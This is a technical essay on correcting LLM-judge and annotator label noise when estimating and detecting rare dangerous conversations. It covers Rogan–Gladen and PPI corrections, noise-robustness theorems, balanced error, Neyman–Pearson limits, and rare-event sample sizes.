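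Another test of the correction used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The votes served as the truth, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and a tenth of the data as the verified sample. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials for each of six models, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen when the verified sample is a random part of the target data. A refinement called PPI++ does better still by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance, so a poor judge has little influence. On three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with about 40 to 50 verified votes per pair, the average 90% interval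 was 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

Win rates near 50% are far above the base rate of a rare class, and Chen and colleagues simulated base rates only down to 10%, but their variance formulas still apply to rare classes. With the running example's error rates and an unlimited supply of judge labels, the formulas give the following numbers of verified labels for a 20% standard error. The last row is the split sample described earlier.

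| Method | Conversations to verify |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.1 million |
| PPI | 2.5 million |
| Random verified sample alone | 250,000 |
| PPI++ | 231,000 |
| Checks split between flagged and unflagged | 30,000 |

When reviewers check conversations at random, the two simpler corrections are about ten times worse than ignoring the judge's labels, and the best correction reduces the number of checks needed by only 7%. The labels are much more useful for choosing which conversations to check.

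Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to outperform the verified sample alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For a rare class, their condition for Rogan–Gladen to do better reduces to f being less than about (1 − m)(1 − 2m)π. In the running example, this limit is 0.0072%, one fourteenth of the actual f.

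*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates π, f and m together, but restricts f and m to ranges that a small verified sample makes plausible. On a dataset of toxic comments and another of unsafe model outputs, this cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately cut the error by up to 23% on the first dataset and over 30% on the second. The gains were largest when verified labels were scarce.

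The theory also covers the case where an analyst fixes the false-positive rate f and the miss rate m at slightly wrong values. The resulting bias doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. An error in m biases the estimate π/(1 − π) times as much as an equal error in f, where π is the base rate. At a base rate of 0.01%, the error in f therefore causes about 10,000 times as much bias.

Sometimes the question is only whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of failures the judge would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit. It certifies the model only if the share the judge actually reports is lower than this by a margin that allows for uncertainty about f and m. With the running example's error rates, the judge would report 0.118% for a model at a limit of 0.02%, and 0.109% for a model with half that failure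 rate. Distinguishing the two requires a very precise estimate of f. *Noisy but Valid* also cautions that the normal approximation behind its test may be less accurate when failures are rare.

The uncertainty can be large even for common behaviour. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models, applies the Rogan–Gladen formula and includes the uncertainty about f and m in its intervals. For the Russian model GigaChat, the corrected rate of authoritarian answers to one set of open questions is 79%, with an interval from 52% to 100%. Treating the judge's error rates as exact would have given a narrower but misleading interval.

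### A judge that flags nothing

Every correction that starts from the judge's labels needs those labels to contain some information about the true class. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate was supposed to flag conversations in which the agent failed. In one batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

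When the gate flags nothing (p = 0), the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero if f is zero and negative if f is positive, provided the gate catches at least some defects. If it catches none, m is 100%, f is 0%, and the formula becomes 0/0. Any true defect rate is then compatible with the result, and the only way to learn more is to read some of the conversations.

Zhang and colleagues also work through an example with a nonzero figure. If the gate flagged 10% of cases and caught about a fifth of the defects, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on f and the exact catch rate. They offer this as an illustration, because they had not measured f and their catch rate refers to recurring patterns of defects rather than individual conversation turns. The test conversations also over-represented the kinds of problem the gate handled worst.

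The judge noticed more suspected bugs than the gate's record suggests. It wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the shopping cart, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring scheme had no category for such faults. The gate did not use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. A count of the judge's notes would have been noisy, but it could have been corrected with a verified sample, which the gate's count could not.

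### Whether the error rates carry over

Reusing f and m from an earlier verified sample saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if the labelling process makes errors at the same rates on the new data. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that people normally use the same judge and prompt on both. However, the material being judged can still change, and the error rates may change with it.

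In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption on exam questions. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its value of 1 − m − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. With a second judge, Gemma was 22 points behind.

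Measuring error rates separately for each model corrected the overconfidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, also with separate verified samples, estimated a difference in the right direction but about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends comparing 1 − m − f across models before sharing error rates. This comparison would have caught the biology case but not the mathematics case, where the difference between the models was small enough to be chance. Even so, the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically tied.

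*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this problem transport failure. It can happen even when the prompts are identical, because a new model may answer in a different style and the judge may react to that style. The paper recommends using a small verified sample to check, for each new model, whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they are not, it recommends recalibrating or making no claim about the model's average score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lacked the data for such a check on pairs of human reviewers. It corrected a judge's verdicts on whether 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar, using error rates from 164 verified pairs. None of the verified pairs compared two human reviewers, and the authors say it is plausible but untested that the error rates apply to such pairs.

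For a rare class, a change far too small to notice in these studies would be enough to ruin the estimate. Suppose a team has measured f as exactly 0.1%, and then exam season brings more harmless chemistry questions, which the labelling process often mistakes for dangerous ones. If f rises to 0.11%, the corrected count goes from 1,000 to 2,112, even though the number of dangerous conversations has not changed. A larger verified sample from before the exams would not help. The safest course is to draw a new verified sample from the data being counted, as Pinterest does, although this work has to be repeated for each new count.

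Human reviewers' error rates can also change. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people miss more positives when positives are rare because they answer "negative" more often, and annotators who see the same mix of cases tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers may therefore catch a larger share of the positives in a verified sample with many added positives than in ordinary traffic. In the study of the ordering agent, two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8 of these.

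When a class is rare, reviewers' false alarms can distort a count more than their misses. Only one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, so a reviewer who wrongly labels one harmless conversation in 10,000 as dangerous would double the estimate from a random verified sample. Having several people confirm each apparent positive removes most false alarms and takes little work, because there are so few to check.

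## What noise-robustness theorems guarantee for a rare class

A classifier can make good decisions even when counting its training labels would give a badly wrong estimate of how common a class is. Several theorems show that, given enough data, training on noisy labels can produce a classifier as good as one trained on correct labels. Each theorem covers a particular goal and pattern of noise. These details matter a lot for a rare class, because a detector that never flags anything can satisfy some of the guarantees.

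### What flat noise does to a probability

Let r be the true probability that a conversation of a given kind is dangerous. Under flat noise, the labelling process recognises a share 1 − m of the dangerous conversations and wrongly marks a share f of the harmless ones. The probability that a conversation of this kind is labelled dangerous is therefore

labelled probability = (1 − m)r + f(1 − r) = f + (1 − f − m)r.

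This is the earlier formula for the labelled share, applied to one kind of conversation instead of the whole dataset. With enough data, a flexible classifier learns the labelled probability and not r. In the running example (f = 0.1%, m = 10%), the two compare as follows:

| True probability of danger | Labelled probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% |
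| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.109% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.100% |

As long as f + m is below 1, inputs with a higher true probability also have a higher labelled probability, so flat noise doesn't change their order. Most of the positive results depend on this.

### When the most probable label survives

If both classes have the same error rate e, the formula becomes

labelled probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(r − 1/2).

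For any e below 50%, label errors don't move any probability across 50%, so the most probable label is still the correct one.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extend this to K classes. If wrong labels fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes, the labelled probability of a class is

e/(K − 1) + [1 − eK/(K − 1)] × its true probability.

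The order of the classes is preserved as long as the bracket is positive, which requires e to be below (K − 1)/K. This limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Below it, a neural network that learns the labelled probabilities exactly from unlimited data reaches the best possible accuracy with no correction for noise. Data were finite in the paper's tests on two ten-class image datasets, but accuracy still fell very slowly until the error rate approached 90%. When every wrong label for a class went to the same other class, the limit was 50%, as in detection.

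In the running example the two error rates differ, and this moves the line. As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) show in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, "dangerous" is the most common label only when

r > (1/2 − f) / (1 − f − m),

which here is 55.5%. Conversations with a true probability between 50% and 55.5% end up on the wrong side. The harm is limited. By an older theorem that Priebe and colleagues quote, the classifier makes at most 25% more errors than the best one possible.

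Once the miss rate m reaches 50%, the line is at 100% and the classifier flags nothing, not even conversations that are certainly dangerous. The labels may still be very informative. With a miss rate of 60%, for example, a dangerous conversation is 400 times as likely as a harmless one to be labelled dangerous, and a classifier with a lower cutoff would use that information.

A bigger problem is that these guarantees concern overall accuracy, and for a rare class the most accurate classifier may be useless even with perfect labels. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) includes a simulation in which two bell-shaped clouds of points overlap and one contains 90% of the data. The lowest possible error rate is 7.0%, and the classifier that achieves it catches only 46% of the smaller class. If the smaller class made up 0.01% of the data, the most accurate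 classifier would catch about one in 6,400 of its members. Label noise would hardly affect that classifier, because it assigns almost nothing to the smaller class.

The theorem is therefore useful for a rare class only if, for some kinds of input, most examples belong to that class. This may well be true of many dangerous requests. For example, requests for step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent are rarely harmless.

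The effect of label noise in the simulation also depends on the learning method. Cannings and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random, which made 79% of the labelled positives wrong. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, still approached the 7.0% error rate as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis did not, because it summarises each labelled class by its average and its share of the data, and the noise distorts both. Its error rate settles only slightly higher, at about 8.6%, but it then catches only 16% of the smaller class instead of 46%. Linear discriminant analysis is reliably robust only when the two classes are equally common.

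### The floor under estimated probabilities

The labelled probability can't fall below f. A conversation with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times as risky as one with a risk of 1 in a million, but its labelled probability is only 9% higher (0.109% against 0.100%). Among 100,000 conversations of each kind, about 109 and 100 would be labelled dangerous, and each count typically varies by about 10 by chance. The labelled probabilities still rank the two kinds correctly in theory, but a classifier can easily get the order wrong in practice.

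This affects any team that uses the probabilities themselves. If the team adds up the estimated probabilities over all its traffic, it gets the inflated count of 10,899 again. When the harm from one mistake would be very large, the team also can't tell which harmless-looking conversations are safe enough to leave unreviewed.

The floor has one use. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, point out that if some inputs are certainly negative and others certainly positive, the lowest labelled probability equals f and the highest equals 1 − m. The base rate then follows from the noisy labels alone:

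π = (labelled share − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates read off a classifier instead of a verified sample. Their estimates were generally reliable on standard datasets, with a model flexible enough to follow the labelled probabilities. (A simple linear model can output probabilities near 0 or 1 whatever the noise.)

I would not rely on this method for a rare class. The estimate of f has to be as precise as before, and the lowest output of a trained model is unreliable. Menon and colleagues suggest replacing the lowest and highest outputs with the 1% and 99% quantiles, which are less sensitive to outliers. But at a base rate of 0.01%, the 99% quantile is still the output for an ordinary harmless conversation. Both quantiles are then close to 0.1%, so the estimated miss rate is close to 100% and the formula for π divides by almost zero.

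The guarantee depends on the assumption that some inputs are certainly negative. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on Neyman–Pearson classification, show that without some assumption of this kind, different combinations of true classes and error rates can produce exactly the same noisy data. In the running example, soup requests could all be harmless with 0.1% of them mislabeled, or every label could be correct and 0.1% of soup requests could be dangerous. People reject the second possibility because of what they know about soup, but no number of labels could rule it out.

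### Correcting the training loss

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its *loss*, a penalty that depends on the prediction and the label. Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss so that label errors cancel on average. Write L₊ for the penalty a prediction would receive if the true class were positive and L₋ for the penalty if it were negative. The corrected penalties are

- for an example labelled positive: [(1 − f)L₊ − mL₋] / (1 − f − m)
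- for an example labelled negative: [(1 − m)L₋ − fL₊] / (1 − f − m).

These average to exactly L₊ over the possible labels of a truly positive example, and to L₋ over those of a truly negative one. Minimising the corrected loss on noisy data therefore has the same target as minimising the ordinary loss on clean data.

About 10 of the 10,000 soup requests are wrongly labelled dangerous. Each of those 10 counts as 1.11 dangerous conversations, for a total of 11.1. Each of the 9,990 correct labels subtracts about 0.0011, which also comes to 11.1. The two totals cancel, so there is correctly no net evidence that soup is dangerous.

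The cancellation depends on knowing f. If the analyst uses 0.09% instead of the true 0.1%, the corrected estimate still puts about 1.1 dangerous conversations among the soup requests, a rate slightly above the true base rate for all traffic. If the analyst uses 0.11%, the estimate is about −1.1. Neither error matters for decisions near 50%, but estimating small risks requires the same precision in f that made the corrected counts so hard to obtain.

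Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method, which weights errors on labelled positives and labelled negatives differently. This moves the cutoff from a labelled probability of 50% to (1 + f − m)/2, or 45% in the running example. They recommend choosing the weight by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, so the user doesn't have to know f and m. On one synthetic dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels wrong.

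Their theorems also bound how far the classifier can be from the best one, and the bound for the corrected loss grows with 1/(1 − f − m). That factor is 1.1 here, so the noise loosens the bound only slightly. However, the bound concerns the error rate over all conversations, and a classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of 0.01%. Unless the bound is below 0.01%, it doesn't guarantee that the classifier catches any dangerous conversations.

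### Balanced error and ranking

Two other measures give the rare class more weight. *Balanced error* is the average of a detector's miss rate (the share of actual positives it fails to flag) and its false-positive rate, so a detector that flags nothing scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The *AUC* measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half.

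Menon and colleagues prove that flat noise leaves the best classifier for both measures unchanged, even if nobody knows the error rates. The proof for balanced error is short. Let c be the contamination of the labelled positives, as before, and let d be the share of labelled negatives that are truly positive. Under flat noise, the wrongly labelled examples are typical of their true class, so a detector with miss rate M and false-positive rate F behaves as follows:

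- it fails to flag a share (1 − c)M + c(1 − F) of the labelled positives
- it flags a share (1 − d)F + d(1 − M) of the labelled negatives.

The average of these two shares is the balanced error measured on the noisy labels, and it simplifies to

noisy balanced error − 1/2 = (1 − c − d)(clean balanced error − 1/2).

If c + d is below 1, a detector that scores better on the noisy measure also scores better on the clean one. The same equation holds for the AUC.

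In the running example c is 0.917 and d is 0.00001, so the factor is 0.08. A perfect detector has a noisy balanced error of 45.9%, and a useless one has 50%. Two detectors with true AUCs of 0.99 and 0.90 would have noisy AUCs of 0.540 and 0.533. The better detector still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks to a twelfth of its true size, and detecting it takes correspondingly more data.

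The same noise gives a factor of 0.9 in one theorem and 0.08 in another because the two factors use different error rates. The 0.9 is 1 − f − m, where f and m are the error rates within each true class. The 0.08 is 1 − c − d, where c and d are the fractions of wrong labels within each labelled group. The two factors are similar for balanced classes, but for a rare class the second can be close to 0 even when the first is close to 1.

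The classifier that minimizes balanced error flags every conversation whose risk is above the base rate. On noisy labels, the equivalent cutoff is the labelled share, 0.109%, which is barely above the floor of 0.1%. The theorem doesn't require knowing f, but the classifier still has to distinguish a labelled probability of 0.100% from one of 0.109%.

Balanced error can also be lower for the less useful of two detectors. Suppose one detector misses 5% of dangerous conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones, while another misses 7% and flags 0.1%. The first has the lower balanced error, 3.0% against 3.55%, but it flags about 100,000 harmless conversations to catch 950 dangerous ones. The second flags about 10,000 harmless conversations to catch 930 dangerous ones.

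Training rarely minimises balanced error directly, because the measure jumps whenever a prediction changes class. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that the equation carries over to the smoother losses used in training only if they are symmetric, meaning that the penalties for a score under the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. With a loss that is not symmetric, such as the widely used logistic loss, noise adds extra terms. For balanced error, the weights of these terms are c/2 on the negatives and d/2 on the positives. In the running example c/2 is 0.46, compared with 0.08 for the objective the user cares about.

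A model flexible enough to learn the labelled probabilities can still find the right cutoff with the logistic loss, so these terms are mainly a problem for simpler models. Symmetric losses did significantly better in the paper's experiments with noisy labels. But the resulting scores can't be converted into probabilities, so a team that wants to review everything above a 5% risk can't use these losses.

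We can know that label noise leaves the optimum unchanged without knowing how good the optimum is. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the best achievable values of both metrics from each example's probability of being positive. Even with 10 million conversations, exactly known probabilities and a known base rate of 0.01%, their 95% error bound for the best AUC is about ±0.06, because the bound depends on the expected number of positives, which is only 1,000.

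### Limiting one kind of error

*Neyman–Pearson classification* caps the rate of one kind of error and, within that limit, minimizes the rate of the other. For example, a safety team might require a detector to miss at most 5% of dangerous conversations while flagging as few harmless ones as possible.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when users ignore label noise. In one example, two classes follow overlapping bell curves, and 15% of each labelled group really belongs to the other class. A cutoff that misses 5% of the *labelled* members of the protected class misses only 0.6% of its true members. That is well within the 5% limit, but the cutoff misclassifies 70% of the other class, when the limit could have been met while misclassifying only 36%.

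This excess caution becomes extreme when the rare class is contaminated. In the running example, 92% of the conversations labelled dangerous are ordinary harmless ones. A detector that misses at most 5% of the conversations with that label must therefore flag about 94.5% of harmless traffic, even if it catches every real danger.

Yao and colleagues correct the limit by estimating the gap between the noisy and the true miss rate:

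gap = c / (1 − c − d) × (flagged share of labelled positives − flagged share of labelled negatives).

The two flagged shares come from the noisy data, but c and d must come from another source. The method also works with lower bounds on the noise, which make it conservative. Unbiased estimates of c and d are not enough, because they overstate the noise about half the time. The correction is then too large, and the true error can exceed the limit. In the running example, c/(1 − c − d) is 11, so any sampling error in the flagged shares is also multiplied by 11.

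Zhang and colleagues remove the need to know the error rates. They assume that the log-odds of each class are a linear function of known features, which restricts the possible true probabilities enough for the noisy data to determine f, m and the base rate together. In one simulation, 10% of each labelled group was wrong and the limit was 5%. With 5,000 examples per labelled group, the results were:

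| Method | Error on the protected class | Error on the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the noise | 0.6% | 62% |
| Yao and colleagues, bounds on the noise | 0.5% | 63% |
| Yao and colleagues, exact noise | 3.8% | 33% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.0% | 28% |

Loose bounds were no better than ignoring the noise. In a three-class simulation with about 7% of labels wrong, a method that ignored the noise misclassified 98% of the one class without an error limit, while the new method misclassified 4%.

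The new method's guarantee is somewhat weaker, because it allows the error to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the data grow. In two of the three simulated cases, the data did not fit the log-odds assumption. The error on the protected class stayed close to the 5% limit in one, but was about 6% in the other, and increasing the data from 1,000 to 5,000 examples per group hardly reduced it. The simulations used labelled groups of equal size with at most 10% contamination, and I have seen no evidence that the method works at 92%.

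For a rare class there is an easier option, which is to limit the *false-positive* rate instead. Only 100 of the 9,989,101 conversations labelled harmless are dangerous, so the false-positive rate measured on them is off by at most 0.001 percentage points. Among detectors with the same false-positive rate, the one that flags the largest share of labelled positives also has the highest true recall, because

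flagged share of labelled positives = (1 − c) × recall + c × false-positive rate.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector with 90% recall flags 7.5% of the labelled positives, and one with 50% recall flags 4.2%. A team can therefore use the noisy labels to choose the better detector without estimating f or m. But to measure that detector's recall, for example to check a promise to miss no more than 5% of dangers, the team still needs c or a verified sample.

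### When errors depend on content

All of these results assume that every input in a class has the same chance of being mislabelled. When that chance varies with the input, the formula for the labelled probability still holds for each kind of input, but with that kind's own error rates, f(x) and m(x), in place of the averages.

Cannings and colleagues give the exact condition under which the most probable label survives. Wherever r is not exactly 50%, f(x) + m(x) must be below 1, and

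[m(x) − f(x)] / [(2r − 1)(1 − f(x) − m(x))] < 1.

For inputs whose true class is certain, this condition means that fewer than half of their labels are wrong. The condition is stricter for less certain inputs. For example, suppose 60% of the conversations of some kind are dangerous, and false alarms among the rest are as rare as in the running example. If the labelling process misses more than 17% of the dangerous conversations, "harmless" becomes the most common label.

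*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) stresses that f(x) + m(x) must be below 1 at every input, not just on average. For a rare class, a low average f does not guarantee this.

Other goals need stronger conditions. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider noise that flips both classes at the same rate e(x), below 50% but different for each input. The true probability r exceeds a cutoff t exactly when

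labelled probability > t + e(x)(1 − 2t).

At t = 50% the second term is zero, so the label errors don't change the decisions. At any other cutoff, the user would need to know e(x) for each input to correct for the errors. Balanced error uses the base rate as its cutoff, which is below 50% for a rare class, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Label errors preserve the ranking of inputs by their probability of belonging to the rare class if errors are most common where the true class is most uncertain and become rarer as it becomes more certain (with a further condition on the difference between the two classes' error rates). This pattern is plausible for many human annotators, but it fails when they make more errors on a harmless kind of input than on a riskier one. Suppose annotators label 2% of harmless chemistry questions as dangerous. Another kind of conversation is dangerous 1% of the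 time, and annotators mislabel 0.1% of both the dangerous and the harmless examples. They therefore label about 1.1% of these conversations as dangerous, so the harmless chemistry questions rank as riskier.

### The same errors, spread out or concentrated

Suppose that each kind of conversation is either entirely harmless or entirely dangerous. If the 9,999 false alarms in the running example are spread evenly, a classifier with enough examples of each kind classifies every kind correctly. If they all fall on the 15,000 harmless chemistry questions described earlier, two thirds of those questions are mislabeled, and the classifier flags all 15,000 along with the 1,000 dangerous conversations. Its precision is then 6% instead of 100%, although f, m, c and d are the same in both cases. More data with the same pattern of errors doesn't help.

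Corrections that assume flat noise make this worse. Subtracting an f of 0.1% from the chemistry questions' labelled probability of 67% and dividing by 0.899 gives an estimated risk of 74%, further from the true value of zero. Testing on labels from the same process is no help either, as these balanced errors show:

| Detector | Correct labels | False alarms spread out | False alarms on chemistry |
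|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only the 1,000 dangers | 0% | 45.87% | 45.87% |
| Flags chemistry questions too | 0.08% | 45.88% | 0.03% |

The perfect detector gets the same poor score under both noise patterns. When the errors are concentrated, the detector that repeats the annotators' mistake appears nearly flawless by comparison.

This extreme case requires a small group. If all 9,999 false alarms fall on one group of harmless conversations, they outnumber its correct labels only when the group has fewer than about 20,000 members, or 0.2% of the data. In general, the group's share of the data must be less than about twice f. A group that small would hardly matter if the target class were common, but here the group can be twenty times the size of that class.

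Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that no algorithm can avoid the problem in general if it sees only noisy labels. If the most probable noisy label differs from the most probable true label on a share ε of the inputs, then in the worst case every such method has an extra error rate of at least ε/2 for two classes, however large the sample. Ordinary training that ignores the noise is nearly optimal in this worst-case sense, with an extra error rate of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. For the chemistry questions, ε is 0.15%. An extra error rate of 0.075% to 0.15% would be negligible in most applications, but here it means 7,500 to 15,000 wrong decisions in a dataset with only 1,000 positives. Overcoming this limit requires information from another source, such as a chemist who checks a few hundred of the flagged questions.

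Missed labels can also be concentrated in one kind of conversation. If the 100 misses are spread evenly, every kind of dangerous conversation loses about a tenth of its labels and the classifier still learns all of them. But if the 100 missed conversations are all of one kind, such as requests in a slang that the annotators don't know, then every example of that kind is labelled harmless and the classifier learns to let such requests through. Mislabelling 51 of the 100 would be enough to cause this. The overall miss rate is still 10%, and ε in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues is now only 0.001%, so the failure is very hard to detect from the overall error rate.

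The slang problem is also harder to discover than the chemistry problem. A reviewer who checks what the detector flags will soon notice harmless chemistry questions, but will never see the slang requests. If half of all dangerous requests came to use the slang, the detector would miss that half, and new labels from the same annotators would record none of the misses.

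## How many examples a rare class needs when labels are noisy

The guarantees in the previous section assume unlimited data. The fourth premise of the dilution argument is that there are enough examples of every kind. Whether that holds depends on how quickly a classifier learns, and classifiers learn rare classes slowly even when every label is correct.

### Learning from correct labels

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studied logistic regression, a model in which the log-odds of a positive are a weighted sum of an example's features. The usual theory keeps the base rate fixed as the dataset grows, and the variance of the estimated weights then falls in proportion to the size of the dataset. Wang instead let the base rate fall towards zero while the number of positives still grew. In that case the variance falls in proportion to the number of positives.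 A simulation with one feature shows the difference:

| Dataset size | Base rate | Expected positives | Mean squared error of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 40 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 80 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016% | 160 | 0.0067 |

The dataset grows a thousandfold from the first row to the last, but the error falls only ninefold, about what one would expect from eight times as many positives.

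A simpler calculation gives the reason. To learn whether a feature matters, one can compare its average among positives with its average among negatives. If the feature varies equally in both groups, the variance of the difference is proportional to

1/positives + 1/negatives.

In the running example, with 1,000 positives and 9,999,000 negatives, almost all of the variance comes from the first term. Discarding 99% of the negatives raises the variance by 1%, while discarding all but 1,000 of them doubles it.

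Wang proves the corresponding result for logistic regression, that discarding negatives loses no accuracy in the limit if those that remain far outnumber the positives. In a simulation with 100,000 examples and a base rate of 0.4%, keeping more than a tenth of the negatives was almost as good as keeping all of them, while keeping as many negatives as positives was clearly worse. A model trained this way overstates the odds of a positive (a hundredfold if only 1% of the negatives remain), but adding the logarithm of the share of negatives kept to the model's constant term corrects this.

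In *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Li, Zhu and Wang (2023) add that the extra negatives can still lower the variance somewhat. For data too large for one computer, they recommend giving every machine a copy of all the positives and dividing the negatives among them.

Another common practice is to add copies of the positives to the training data. Copies contain no new information, and Wang finds that they can do harm. If each positive gets a random number of extra copies, one on average, the variance rises by 25% because some positives count more than others by chance.

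### Balancing the classes doesn't clean the labels

With noisy labels, people can only discard *labelled* negatives and copy *labelled* positives, and neither lowers contamination. If a team discards 99% of the labelled negatives in the running example, it still has 10,899 labelled positives, of which 9,999 are harmless. If it instead makes ten copies of each labelled positive, both counts grow tenfold and contamination stays at 92%.

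Discarding labelled negatives can even remove the majority of correct labels that the dilution argument relies on. About 10 of the 10,000 soup requests are wrongly labelled "dangerous". A team that keeps only as many labelled negatives as labelled positives will keep about 11 of the other 9,990. Correct labels on soup requests then outnumber wrong ones by only 11 to 10 on average, and nearly two times in five the wrong labels are the majority. The team can avoid this by converting the model's outputs back to the original class proportions. A 50% probability of the label "dangerous" in the full data corresponds to 99.9% in the balanced sample, so without the conversion a 50% cutoff would have to rise to 99.9%.

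### The effective number of positives

Contamination also reduces how much each labelled positive can teach. Suppose that some feature is higher by an amount D, on average, in dangerous conversations than in harmless ones. Only 8.3% of the labelled positives are dangerous, so under flat noise their average is higher by only 0.083D. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so making up for a signal k times weaker takes k² times as many examples. The labelled positives are therefore worth

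effective positives = labelled positives × (label precision)² = correctly labelled positives × label precision.

In the running example, that is 900 × 0.083, or about 74, compared with 1,000 if the labels were clean. Matching 1,000 clean positives would take 13.5 times as much data, or 135 million conversations.

The number falls very fast as the class gets rarer, because both the count of recognised positives and the precision shrink. If dangerous conversations were ten times rarer, the labelling process would recognise 90 of them with a precision of 0.9%. Ten million labelled conversations would then contain less information about danger than one correctly labelled positive among clean negatives.

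This approximation assumes flat noise, plentiful negatives and a feature that varies about equally in both classes. It also assumes a signal weak enough that even the riskiest-looking conversations are mostly harmless. Wang's theorem applies to a similar setting, such as phoning while driving, which makes an accident more likely but still unlikely.

The rule is too pessimistic for the many dangerous requests that are more distinctive than that. What matters is label precision among the conversations the classifier already treats as similar. If 0.1% of those conversations are dangerous, precision is 47%, and 1,000 dangerous conversations are as useful as about 430 correctly labelled ones. If 1% are dangerous, precision is 90%, and 1,000 are as useful as about 810. Flat noise therefore does the most harm at the start of learning, when the classifier hasn't yet learned which features matter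 and has to compare the labelled positives with everything else.

### The same cost in genetics

Geneticists encountered this problem when looking for gene variants that are more common in people with a disease. In *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005) calculated how many more people a study needs when some diagnoses are wrong. For a disease with prevalence K, the increase in sample size needed to offset diagnosing healthy people as ill grows roughly like (1 − K)/K, which has no upper limit as the disease gets rarer. The increase needed to offset missed patients shrinks like K/(1 − K), because they are few compared with the healthy people they are grouped with.

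Their worked example is a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, with a prevalence of 2%. If 1% of healthy people receive the diagnosis, the study needs 921 diagnosed patients instead of 486, or 1.9 times as many. The rule above predicts 2.2 times, which is close given that this gene's signal is not weak. In another example, with 250 diagnosed patients, 250 controls and a prevalence of 1%, the same error rate cut the chance of detecting a real association from about 99% to 33%. Missing up to 15% of the patients made almost no difference. (These studies recruit a fixed number of diagnosed patients, so a missed patient doesn't make the sample smaller. In the running example, misses do cost a tenth of the positives.)

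Tsoi, Stuart and colleagues (2017) dealt with contamination of this kind in real data in *Large scale meta-analysis characterizes genetic architecture for common psoriasis associated variants*. One of their eight datasets came from the testing company 23andMe, where 16,120 customers reported having psoriasis and 254,909 reported not having it. The reported prevalence was therefore 5.9%, about three times the known figure. Of 36 known risk variants, 34 were also less common among the customers who reported psoriasis than among patients diagnosed by dermatologists. Assuming that the self-reported patients were a mixture of people with and without psoriasis, Tsoi and colleagues used the size of this gap to estimate that only 36% really had it, which gave a corrected prevalence of 2.1%.

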